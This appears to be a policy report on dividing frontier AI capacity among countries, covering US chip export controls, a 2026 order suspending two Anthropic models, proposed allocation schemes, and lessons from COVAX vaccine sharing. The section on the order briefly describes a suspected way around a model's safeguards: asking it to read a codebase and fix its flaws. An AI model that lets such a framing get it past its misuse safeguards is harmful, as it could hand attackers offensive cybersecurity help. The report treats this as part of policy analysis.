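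The GAIN AI Act's main ideas survived as the core principles of the H200 rule, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Banks's newer bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would put similar conditions into law. Before licensing weaker AI chips for countries of concern, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity. The bill would also ban exports of the most advanced chips to those countries for 18 months.

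Senators added it to this year's defence bill in July, together with two other measures on chip exports. Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include all three in the final package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, though the GAIN AI Act also came close before it failed.

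| | GAIN AI Act | H200 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers placed behind Americans | Embargoed countries and countries of concern | China and Macau | Countries of concern |
| Who vouches for American supply | The exporter | The exporter | The Commerce Department |
| Test of American supply | No backlog, and first refusal for 15 business days | No abnormal delay, no diverted factory capacity, and a volume cap | No harm to supply and no diverted factory capacity |
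| Status in early December 2026 | Dropped in December 2025 | In force | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |

None of the three measures puts American buyers ahead of allied ones. A German company competes with an American one for Nvidia's chips on price, credit and timing. But if a later Congress wanted to protect American buyers from allied competition, it would only have to add allies to the list of countries.

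### Renting chips in a third country

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting advanced chips instead of buying them. Since 2023 it had needed a licence to buy them anywhere in the world, and the Bureau repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026 (summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, 2026). But the Bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a company in Beijing.

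The Bureau closed most of this gap on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau's release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The release uses "super intelligence" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in official documents.

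The rule requires a licence from anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre knowing that it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites. If a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived, it needs a licence then. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

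The rule covers both training and running models, but it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. A Chinese company may still rent a few hundred advanced chips abroad, which are enough to run an open-weight model for a modest number of users but far too few to train a frontier model.

The same rule now requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of these countries is under an embargo, but the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. Amazon can therefore receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while shipments to a Malaysian company's data centre need one. Malaysians may have as much computing time as before, but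 American companies will control more of it.

The five governments also have to police their own companies. The Bureau warned that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the export control system. The Bureau added the five countries and made these demands for security reasons, not to save chips for Americans. But the effect on a Brazilian hospital waiting for a licence could be much the same, because the supplier may give its place in the queue to a buyer who needs no licence.

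### Models: from chosen partners to a general ban

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, a private company, was deciding which countries could use Mythos, its cybersecurity model and one of the most capable models in the world. It released Mythos in April only to chosen partners and later extended access to partners in fifteen countries.

By June, Anthropic was offering a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, was available to a more limited set of users, as Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

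The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. As Anthropic understood it, the suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had received only verbal evidence of this. It objected that the finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

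Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model. According to Wiley Rein, the Bureau had long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server, without being able to download it, is not an export. Anthropic's customers used Fable 5 this way, so the order is hard to reconcile with that position. Other developers could no longer rely on keeping their models' parameters in the United States to stay outside the controls.

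### Why Americans lost access too

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order barred only foreign nationals and did not itself require a general shutdown. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Whether the order applied to a user therefore depended on their citizenship, which an AI company ordinarily has no reason to record.

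Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off Americans travelling abroad while leaving access open to a French engineer in Chicago. Checking passports would have taken far longer than one evening, and would not have covered customers who reach the model through other companies' software. If an American bank connected Fable 5 to its internal tools through a single account, Anthropic could not tell which employee had typed a request, or whether an automated agent had sent it on behalf of a colleague in Mumbai. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that such indirect use might also break the rules.

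Serving even one foreign user would have breached the order, so Anthropic's only safe option was to switch both models off. Its other models stayed available.

Access came back in stages. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the authorities allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5 in late June. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions entirely, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

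OpenAI faced a milder version of the same treatment. At the government's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch. Digital Journal reported that only users in the United States had access to this first release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the process was not "quite" what the company considered optimal, but OpenAI complied without any public order. Also in June, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement in which developers offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

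### From a security order to rationing

The June order was a security measure, not rationing, and it gave no American user more capacity. But a government that wanted to ration models among countries would act on the same companies, and the episode shows how much power it would have over them.

It could act very quickly. Foreign customers had no notice and no chance to appeal, and their contracts with Anthropic could not keep the service running once it became illegal. The order also made no exception for allies. By contrast, the GAIN AI Act would have exempted many close partners from its licence requirement, and the AI Diffusion Rule had a tier for them.

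Rationing access by country would be easier than enforcing the ban, because rationing can tolerate mistakes. A home-first rule would still mostly achieve its aim if one user in twenty ended up in the wrong group, whereas a ban fails if a single excluded person gets through. Anthropic had already set different busy-hour limits for customers on different plans. It could also set limits by billing country or by the location of a customer's headquarters, which is the test the Bureau now applies to those who rent chips.

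The staged return of Mythos 5 also showed that officials can run a short priority list. They chose a few American firms whose work they considered important and gave them access first. Extending such a list to thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries in many countries would require criteria, and the government published none for the firms it chose in June.

The US government's power covers only models that American companies keep on their own servers, so the government could not have recalled an open-weight model in the same way. Using that power also encourages customers to look for other suppliers. Some European lawmakers were calling it a "kill switch" before the government lifted the order.

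### What Beijing controls

China's rules on AI models mainly govern who may offer them within China. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must follow official limits on content. If its service could influence public opinion, it must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators can order foreign services that break the rules to be blocked. The rules do not apply to services offered only abroad, so they do not determine which other countries may use a Chinese model.

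The Chinese government keeps a list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. In August 2020, when the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, China added several kinds of AI to the list, including recommendation algorithms and software that lets people interact with machines by speech or text. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's consent to hand over TikTok's algorithm. The categories are broad enough that officials could try to apply them to the parameters of a language model.

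Beijing would have to restrict foreign access to a Chinese model before the developer published it. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2.6, and DeepSeek have both released parameters for anyone to download. A government could withdraw Fable 5 just by sending Anthropic a letter, because the company held every copy. Beijing could stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, or make it charge foreigners for access through Chinese servers, but foreign users would keep the copies of Kimi K2.6 they already had.

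## What schemes for dividing capacity among countries are on offer?

Market prices and American export licences divide almost all frontier AI capacity among countries today, and neither guarantees any country a minimum amount in a shortage. Of the seven schemes compared here, only the market is fully in use. Home-first rules, supplier tiers and contracts that give countries access in exchange for data-centre sites are partly in use. Allied pools and global funds have been proposed, but mostly without rules for a shortage. The version of tradable national entitlements described here is adapted from fisheries and pollution control.

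### Price and long-term contracts

In a market, sellers decide who gets capacity. Developers sell tokens, and data centre owners sell chip-hours or reserve whole clusters for customers who sign long contracts. The scheme needs no trigger because prices adjust continuously. Courts enforce the contracts, including take-or-pay terms. A supplier that fails to deliver owes whatever compensation the contract provides, but money is of little use to a hospital if nobody has chips to rent.

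The main attraction of allocating chips by price is that no official has to judge whether a bank in Lagos needs a chip more than a laboratory in Lima. Each buyer decides what a chip is worth to it, and high rents help pay for new data centres. Buyers also adapt quickly. In September 2026, for example, those who could not get new chips turned to H100s.

But a buyer's bid also depends on how much money it has. Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, which leaves governments little room for expensive AI policies. A health ministry that badly needs capacity could be outbid by a start-up that makes video filters.

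Prices also allocate only the capacity that developers choose to sell. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company says that demand for compute has exceeded its capacity and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". The paper concludes from this that Anthropic sells less inference than customers would buy because it values the compute more for research than for revenue. A foreign government therefore competes for compute with the developer's own researchers as well as with other customers.

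Defenders of the market can argue that poor countries need money or discounts, neither of which requires a new allocation system. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from a British research centre, suggests that AI companies could charge less in poorer countries. At the time, individuals paid the same price worldwide for leading AI subscriptions, such as $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. But when a company's chips are running at capacity, every discounted token replaces one sold at full price, so companies are likely to withdraw discounts when poor countries need them most.

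### A home-first rule

Under a home-first rule, the government of the supplying country puts domestic buyers ahead of foreign ones in the queue, but does not set quantities. The rule takes effect when domestic buyers have to wait. The government enforces it for chips by refusing export licences, and could apply it to models by ordering developers to answer domestic requests first. A seller that broke the rule would risk fines and the loss of its licences.

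Rules that put some buyers ahead of others exist only in narrow forms. The conditions on H200 sales put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The Defense Production Act also lets the US government move chosen customers ahead of others for parts in short supply, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that using it for data centre equipment could misfire in such a fast-moving industry. Leicht predicts, but does not recommend, that priority for American buyers will spread from chips to models, with American firms becoming the "buyers of first resort" for tokens produced in the United States.

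A general home-first rule would be much harsher on foreign customers than cutting everyone by the same percentage. Suppose a developer can serve 100 units of demand, while domestic customers want 90 and foreign customers want 30. Under the same percentage cut, each group would get 83% of what it wanted. Under a home-first rule, domestic customers would get all 90 units and foreign customers the remaining 10, a third of what they wanted. If domestic demand then grew by 10%, foreign customers would be left with a single unit.

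A supporter could argue that a government answers to its own citizens, who live beside the data centres and share a power grid with them. Opposition to data centres is already growing in the United States. It might grow faster if local hospitals had to wait for capacity while foreign companies received it.

The practical objection is that foreign customers cannot plan around leftover capacity, so they would look for other suppliers, and the home industry would lose revenue that helps pay for expansion. A legislature could partly address this objection by honouring existing contracts and guaranteeing foreign customers a minimum. In the example above, a minimum of 10 units would protect them from the growth in domestic demand, but some domestic customers would have to wait.

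### Tiers set by the supplying government

A tier system also leaves the decision to the supplying government, which sorts foreign countries into tiers instead of putting them all behind domestic buyers. The government can divide chips, measured by total processing performance, or access to particular models. The tiers apply whether or not capacity is scarce. The government enforces them through licences and inspections, and it may tighten the limits on a country that lets chips leak to a forbidden buyer.

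The AI Diffusion Rule was a complete scheme for dividing capacity among countries, and today's country groups and negotiated Gulf licences are a partial one. After the Trump administration abandoned the rule, *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) proposed a looser division. The United States and its closest allies would keep the data centres that train the most capable models, while other partners would receive "subfrontier" levels of compute. Washington would also help those partners develop and use AI applications, so that they had less reason to want their own frontier-scale data centres.

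Egan would offer different terms to different partners. Australia and the United Kingdom would become trusted partners at the frontier through AUKUS, their security pact with the United States. Brazil and India would negotiate tailored agreements. The Gulf states would host large data centres, with safeguards to stop those states from overtaking the United States.

Egan argues that a supplier gains more influence by supplying than by refusing. Countries that build on American technology need China's less, and Washington can attach security conditions to what it sends. Tiers also allow some trade with countries Washington only partly trusts, which a simple list of friends and enemies would not.

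She also acknowledges the main danger, that relying too much on restrictions alienates allies and encourages rival supply chains. Even close allies were already calling for non-American compute when she wrote. One remedy is to let countries earn a higher tier by meeting published conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest negotiating preferential export rules with allies instead of imposing them, so that they have a stake in keeping the security standards.

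Neither remedy deals with scarcity, because a tier limits how many chips a country may import but doesn't guarantee it any. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country import chips up to its cap, but it would not have obliged anyone to sell to it. Even a top-tier country would have had to wait for supply alongside other buyers.

### Cheap power or sites in return for access

A country that wants a firmer promise could negotiate with a developer or cloud company for a guaranteed amount of frontier inference, offering cheap electricity, land or fast permits for a data centre in return. The guarantee would take effect once the data centre opened and would matter most in a shortage. If the company stopped serving it, the country could cut off the power, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't run.

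Leicht calls this "compute for access" and proposes it for middle powers, countries with some wealth and influence but no realistic chance of building frontier models themselves. Under a framework agreement, a developer would supply the government directly and follow basic terms in its contracts with the country's businesses. Limited versions already exist in OpenAI's Stargate agreements with individual countries. Leicht considers a technology deal between Britain and the United States the closest to his model, but it had stalled when he wrote.

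He separates three dangers that need different protection:

- A supplier may keep raising its prices. The country needs to be able to switch to another company's models.
- A supplier may cut deliveries to use its chips for something else, such as a large training run. Buying from several suppliers in different places helps, as does having some compute at home.
- A supplier may cut the country off completely. The country then needs a secure domestic data centre for its most sensitive work and a weaker but dependable developer to fall back on, such as France's Mistral.

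Leicht does not recommend preparing for complete independence, because a country that ran its whole economy that way in normal times would go broke.

The host's threat to cut the power could be enough to make a company keep its promise. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. Suppose the company has promised the host a fifth of this capacity at current prices, and rents then double. The company could earn an extra $40 million a month by selling that fifth to someone else, but losing the site would cost it about $360 million a month. The threat works only if the company believes the host would act, and a host that gets its own AI services from the same data centre would hesitate to cut the power.

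Cheap power may not be enough to win such a promise. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that subsidising electricity for data centres is probably a waste of money. In their model, a 100-megawatt American site is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, and doubling the price of its electricity lowers that value by $441 million. By the same arithmetic, free electricity would add only about 4%.

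Leicht could reply that the country's money buys guaranteed access, so it is not simply a gift to the industry. A country can also offer speed. In the same model, an 18-month delay costs an American site $877 million, about twice the cost of doubling its electricity price. Projects in Germany take 18 months longer than in the United States, so its best offer could be to quickly approve a site and connect it to the grid. This option does less for poor countries without spare power or capital.

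The scheme is weaker against a government than against a company, because Washington would not itself lose the data centre if it ordered a cut-off. Leicht expects American technology companies with money at stake abroad to lobby against such an order. The June 2026 order is limited evidence for this, since Anthropic objected publicly but switched its models off that evening. Lobbying might shorten a cut-off, but the host would have to cope until the lobbying worked.

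### A pool among allies

In a pool, member governments would decide together how to divide capacity. They could share chip-hours, or the use of data centres they had paid for jointly. Sharing would start when a shortage reached an agreed severity, and inspectors would check that members delivered what they owed. A member that kept its capacity for itself would lose the right to use the other members' capacity.

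The closest detailed proposal is the "compute coalition" of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, though it leaves open most of the question of how to divide capacity. The coalition would be a loose network of democracies with no formal international structure. Members would speed up security reviews of one another's investments, coordinate tax and safety-testing rules, secure critical minerals together and share safety research. They might also give one another preferential access to chips.

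This is mainly a plan for building more capacity in democratic countries. It does not specify the members, each member's share, how bad a shortage must be before sharing begins, or a penalty for a member that serves itself first. Australia could join, approve data centres quickly and still have no claim on anyone's chips in a crisis.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to AI the findings of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for long periods without ruining them. In the arrangements that lasted, communities tended to define who belonged and what they shared, link what members took to what they contributed, use monitors who answered to the members, and start with mild penalties. A compute pool built this way might meter its members' data centres, punish a first breach by reducing the member's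 next allocation, and expel only repeat offenders.

Linking withdrawals to contributions would be difficult because members would contribute such unequal amounts. If each set aside the same fraction of its compute, the United States would contribute at least 15 times as much as the whole European Union. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that allies contribute other things. The Netherlands and Japan make advanced chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips. With India, the allies would also bring total electricity generation to nearly three times that of the United States alone, at a time when American grids and local opposition are limiting construction.

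Those contributions give Washington a reason to join, but in a shortage its own companies would still want the chips. Joint ownership would protect members better than a promise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would pool money to build frontier computing clusters. It estimates that a cluster typically costs around ten times as much as a training run on it. The plan concerns training, but members could use the same machines for inference. They would own part of the hardware, although the host country could still take control of it.

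States already pool computing on a smaller scale. Garrido-Merchán cites EuroHPC, a European initiative that provides broad access to publicly funded computing power. It shows that governments will share the cost of machines, but not whether they would give up commercial capacity that their own companies wanted.

### National entitlements that can be traded

One scheme would give each country a tradable quota of AI capacity. Fisheries regulators often divide a total catch into quotas that fishers can trade, and some governments do the same with permits to pollute. For AI, a treaty conference would decide each country's share, which could be measured in hours of a specified chip running a specified model. Countries could hold their entitlements permanently or receive them only after an international agency declared a shortage. The agency would record trades and meter deliveries. A supplier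 that delivered too little would owe the missing hours plus a penalty, and a country that used too much would receive less in the next period.

Suppose the treaty set aside 10% of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. Dividing them by population would give every country about 41 chips per million people. A country of 50 million would get the right to use about 2,050 chips, worth roughly $180 million a year at $10 an hour per chip. If its hospitals and ministries could use only 500, it could lease out the rest for about $136 million a year and spend the money on power lines or nurses.

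Trading would let a country benefit from its share without running the chips itself. A country with a poor electricity grid could lease out its share instead of building a data centre, and the chips would still be used by whoever needed them most. In an emergency, though, a government that had leased out its whole share might be unable to buy it back. The treaty could prevent this by making part of each share untradable or by keeping leases short.

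Measuring AI capacity would be harder than counting fish, because a supplier could meet its quota with slow service or a weaker model. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for sharing computing among institutions such as universities and hospitals, warns that simple payments per token can encourage poor service or false reporting unless measurement and dispute procedures are credible. Inspectors could send unannounced test requests and compare the answers with what paying customers receive, but suppliers would have to give them access.

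Getting the first 10% would be even harder. A government can create fishing quotas because it controls its own waters, but a treaty conference does not control data centres in Virginia. The United States would have to agree, and the owners would want compensation. At $10 an hour each, leasing all 340,000 chips would cost about $30 billion a year. The scheme could start with a much smaller share, but each country would then get correspondingly less.

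### A global reserve or a share based on need

Under this last scheme, an international body would allocate capacity using criteria such as poverty, lack of access or an emergency. It could hand out chip-hours, cloud credits or money. Regular support would start when donors paid, and an emergency reserve would open when the body declared a crisis. The body could withdraw cloud access from recipients that broke its conditions, but it would have no comparable hold over donors, and a voluntary fund would have less money if a government failed to pay into it.

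Researchers have proposed several versions:

- *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly.
- GovAI considers a shared pool of computing, modelled on the way states fund particle physics at CERN, and subsidies for cloud computing. Subsidies are more flexible because recipients need not buy hardware and donors can adjust the amount.
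- NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) would connect regional hubs, shared compute and a voluntary trust fund or credit mechanism.
- Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, recommend a public compute strategy that covers running models as well as developing them. Funders would look at reported results before renewing support.

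In a February 2026 speech published on the United Nations website, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes an earlier report by Guterres that set the aim of an "irreducible minimum capacity" for every country. That report sorts countries into five tiers by how developed their AI capacity is, so the lowest tier has the strongest claim to help. The United States also sorts countries into tiers, but mainly by how much it trusts them.

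If the fund spent all $3 billion on renting GB300s at $10 an hour, it could run about 34,000 of them for one year, slightly fewer than Washington has allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy. Since the fund would also pay for training and data, it would provide much less computing than that. It could help many countries start using AI, but it could not protect them from a global shortage.

Countries committed even less at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), takes note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which it describes as "voluntary and non-binding". It does not promise any amount of compute or set shares. In October, the UN Development Programme and GSMA, the mobile operators'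 trade association, took a more practical step by agreeing to work on Africa's access to compute, as reported by Whitehead (2026) in *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*.

Supporters give leading countries both self-interested and generous reasons to share. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis argue that sharing could win diplomatic partners and strengthen common defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. It could also speed up growth in poor countries and help them develop AI for their own needs.

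GovAI concedes that buying computing power for other states will often go against the interests of the countries that have most of it. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so free tokens would not reach them. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* adds that sharing can recreate dependence, and that earlier benefit-sharing schemes, including those in global health, rarely reduced imbalances of power.

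One reply is to give donors something in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to offer AI resources to countries that join a safety treaty. Under one proposal, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states to become certified itself. The trade restrictions would provide the penalty that voluntary funds lack. However, a poor country's share would then depend on its conduct as well as its need.

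An emergency reserve is also expensive, because its chips sit idle between crises and are soon out of date. The body in charge could rent them out for work that can stop at short notice, such as processing old records, and take them back when an emergency began. The rent would cover part of the cost, and the machines would already be running when a country needed them.

The table compares the seven schemes. The entries for allied pools, tradable entitlements and global reserves describe how complete versions could work.

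| Scheme | Who decides | What they divide | What starts it | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and long-term contracts | Developers and data centre owners | Tokens, chip-hours and reserved clusters | Always running | Courts and payments due under the contract |
| Home-first rule | Supplying government | Places in the queue | Domestic buyers have to wait | Refused export licences, or orders to developers |
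| Supplier tiers | Supplying government | Permitted chips or models | Always running | Licences, inspections and tighter limits |
| Power or sites for access | Host country and company, by contract | Guaranteed inference | The data centre opens | The host can cut the power |
| Allied pool | Member governments | Chip-hours or shares in joint data centres | A shortage of agreed severity | Inspection, then loss of drawing rights |
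| Tradable entitlements | Treaty conference, then an agency | Hours of a specified chip and model | Always running, or a declared shortage | Metering, and deductions from later shares |
| Global reserve or need-based share | International body | Money, cloud credits or chip-hours | Donors pay, or the body declares an emergency | Withdrawal from recipients, but little hold over donors |

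## What did the sharing of COVID-19 vaccines show?

In 2021 an international programme called COVAX tried to share COVID-19 vaccines among more than 190 countries and territories. It combined two of the schemes described above: its members pooled their purchases, and an international body divided the doses by a published rule. Countries went short because there was too little vaccine, and hardly ever because suppliers distrusted them, so the episode is evidence about scarcity but not about security.

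### A pool with two kinds of member

Four organisations launched COVAX in April 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available. They were the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN children's agency UNICEF, CEPI, which funds the development of vaccines against epidemics, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries. Many candidate vaccines were likely to fail, so a government that relied on one or two manufacturers could end up with nothing. COVAX planned to order from many manufacturers, which would give each member a claim on whichever vaccines worked. It eventually signed agreements covering 11 candidates, and regulators approved ten of them (Gavi, 2022).

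Richer members, which COVAX called self-financing, paid for their own doses. Donors paid for the doses of 92 lower-income countries through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. The self-financing members made the pool's orders larger and in return got insurance against backing the wrong vaccine. Gavi particularly wanted to attract countries that had money but too little bargaining power to win their own contracts in a shortage. Some of these countries had missed out on vaccines in the 2009 flu pandemic.

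In September 2020, WHO proposed the rule for dividing the doses. In the first phase, every member would receive doses in proportion to its population, regardless of its wealth or how badly the virus had hit it. The first doses would cover 3% of its people, enough for health and care workers in most countries, and later deliveries would raise this to 20%, enough for most older and medically vulnerable people. A country of 50 million would get doses for 1.5 million people at first and 10 million in total.

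In the second phase, countries at greater risk would receive further doses sooner. WHO planned to judge risk by how fast the virus was spreading, whether influenza was spreading too, how strong the health system was and how full the hospitals were. Ethicists disagreed about whether the first phase's equal shares were fair when needs differed, but a government could at least work out its share before it joined.

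### Half the doses by the deadline

COVAX's first international shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, 78 days after Britain began its public vaccination campaign. Within six weeks COVAX had shipped doses to 100 countries, but deliveries then slowed sharply. By the end of the year it had delivered 957 million doses, less than half of the 2 billion it had planned, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*.

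Governments of rich countries bought vaccines early and in bulk. *A new definition for global bioethics* cites an analysis that found that high-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved more than half of the doses. By December 2021, people around the world had received 9.72 billion doses, but low-income countries had received only 73 million of them, less than 1%.

In a later analysis of the programme, Gavi (2024) judges the same year less harshly, counting 830 million doses delivered to the 92 subsidised countries against a target of 950 million, a shortfall of 13%. The two assessments differ mainly because the 2 billion target also included doses for self-financing members, some of which had bought vaccines elsewhere. But Gavi's annual total does not show how late the doses came. In the subsidised countries other than India, only 3% of people had received a full course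 by June 2021, compared with 27% by December.

In 2022 the shortage turned into a surplus. By the end of that year, 53% of people in the subsidised countries had received a full course, rising to 57% by the end of 2023, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). In low-income countries, though, only 36% had received at least one dose.

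COVAX closed at the end of 2023 after shipping 1.98 billion doses, nearly its original goal but two years late. By then few governments wanted more. Subsidised countries had expected to need 550 million doses in 2023 but had requested only 120 million by September. In July 2023 COVAX still had $2.7 billion unspent (Usher 2023, *Gavi commits USD 1.65 billion for COVID vaccines*).

### How COVAX ended up at the back of the queue

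COVAX began with no money of its own. Rich governments could risk public funds on vaccines that might fail, but COVAX had to win pledges from donors and then wait for them to pay. The wider programme it belonged to raised $23.5 billion, two-thirds of it for COVAX, but an external review found the fundraising too slow, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’*. Gavi estimates that the delay put COVAX several months behind in ordering vaccines.

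Those months mattered because manufacturers served earlier customers first. Suppose a factory makes 50 million doses a month, and a rich country has ordered 300 million before COVAX orders 100 million. If the factory fills the orders in sequence, COVAX receives nothing for six months. If it splits each month's output in proportion to the orders, COVAX receives 12.5 million doses in the first month, and the rich country gets its last dose after eight months instead of six. Gavi now recommends arranging such parallel deliveries before the next pandemic.

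COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. Nearly three-quarters of its initial supply came from there, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government halted exports to vaccinate its own population, leaving COVAX 90 million doses short that spring. Exports to COVAX did not resume until November. In practice, this was a home-first rule, and COVAX's contract with the manufacturer did not protect it from the Indian government's decision.

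The European Union took a milder step. From the end of January 2021, companies that had sold vaccines to the EU in advance needed authorisation to export doses made there. The rule exempted shipments to the countries COVAX subsidised, and officials approved almost all other requests. In the best-known refusal, Italy blocked about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia that March. The rule probably did little direct damage to COVAX, but Italy's refusal showed that even a rich, friendly country could lose doses it had paid for.

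Many of COVAX's richer members also bought vaccines outside the pool. Some were already negotiating with manufacturers while COVAX was being set up, and WHO's Mariângela Simão said in a 2020 report published by the Pulitzer Center that such deals were "a danger in a way" to the plan. COVAX made this easy by letting members give up their doses if they found enough elsewhere. That option may have persuaded more rich countries to join, but it also let them keep COVAX as insurance while competing with it for the same doses. Every interviewee in *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, a study of drug companies' dealings with COVAX, identified these outside deals as a major obstacle.

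These causes compounded one another. COVAX got its money late, so it signed contracts late and had few approved vaccines to distribute in early 2021. It therefore depended on one Indian factory and on the Indian government's decisions. Earlier funding would have improved its place in the queue and spread its orders across more suppliers. But it would not have stopped a government from blocking exports, and the richest countries could still have outbid COVAX.

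### What the missed targets cost

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated how many deaths vaccines prevented in 185 countries and territories between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. Their model divided each population by age and tracked people as they caught the virus, recovered or died, and later lost immunity. They fitted it to each country's excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) to infer how fast the virus had spread. Then they ran the model again without vaccines and compared the two death tolls.

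A modelling study estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths, 63% of those that would otherwise have occurred. To estimate how many more deaths would have been prevented if vaccination targets had been met, the researchers simulated higher vaccination in every country that fell short, so that each just reached the target on the last day of the study period. They did this for COVAX's 20% target in the subsidised countries and for WHO's later 40% target in every country.

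| Income group | Full course by 8 December 2021 | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people | Further deaths prevented at 20% | Further deaths prevented at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 66 | none | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 37 | none | 51,000 |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 22 | 76,000 | 348,000 |
| Low | 4% | 3 | 82,000 | 200,000 |

Meeting the 20% target would have prevented about 157,000 more deaths, and meeting the 40% target about 599,000. The first figure is less than 1% of the deaths that vaccines did prevent, partly because only 41 countries missed the 20% target. But in low-income countries, vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths if the 20% target had been met, and more than twice as many if the 40% target had been met. Gavi gives a higher coverage figure for low-income countries, 13% in January 2022, which would imply that missing the targets led to fewer deaths. Even that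 figure was far below the world figure of 60%.

The estimates depend on uncertain data. Many poor countries do not record all deaths, so the researchers used modelled figures for those countries. They also assumed that the virus would have spread in the same way without vaccines, although governments would probably have kept stricter rules. The analysis excludes China.

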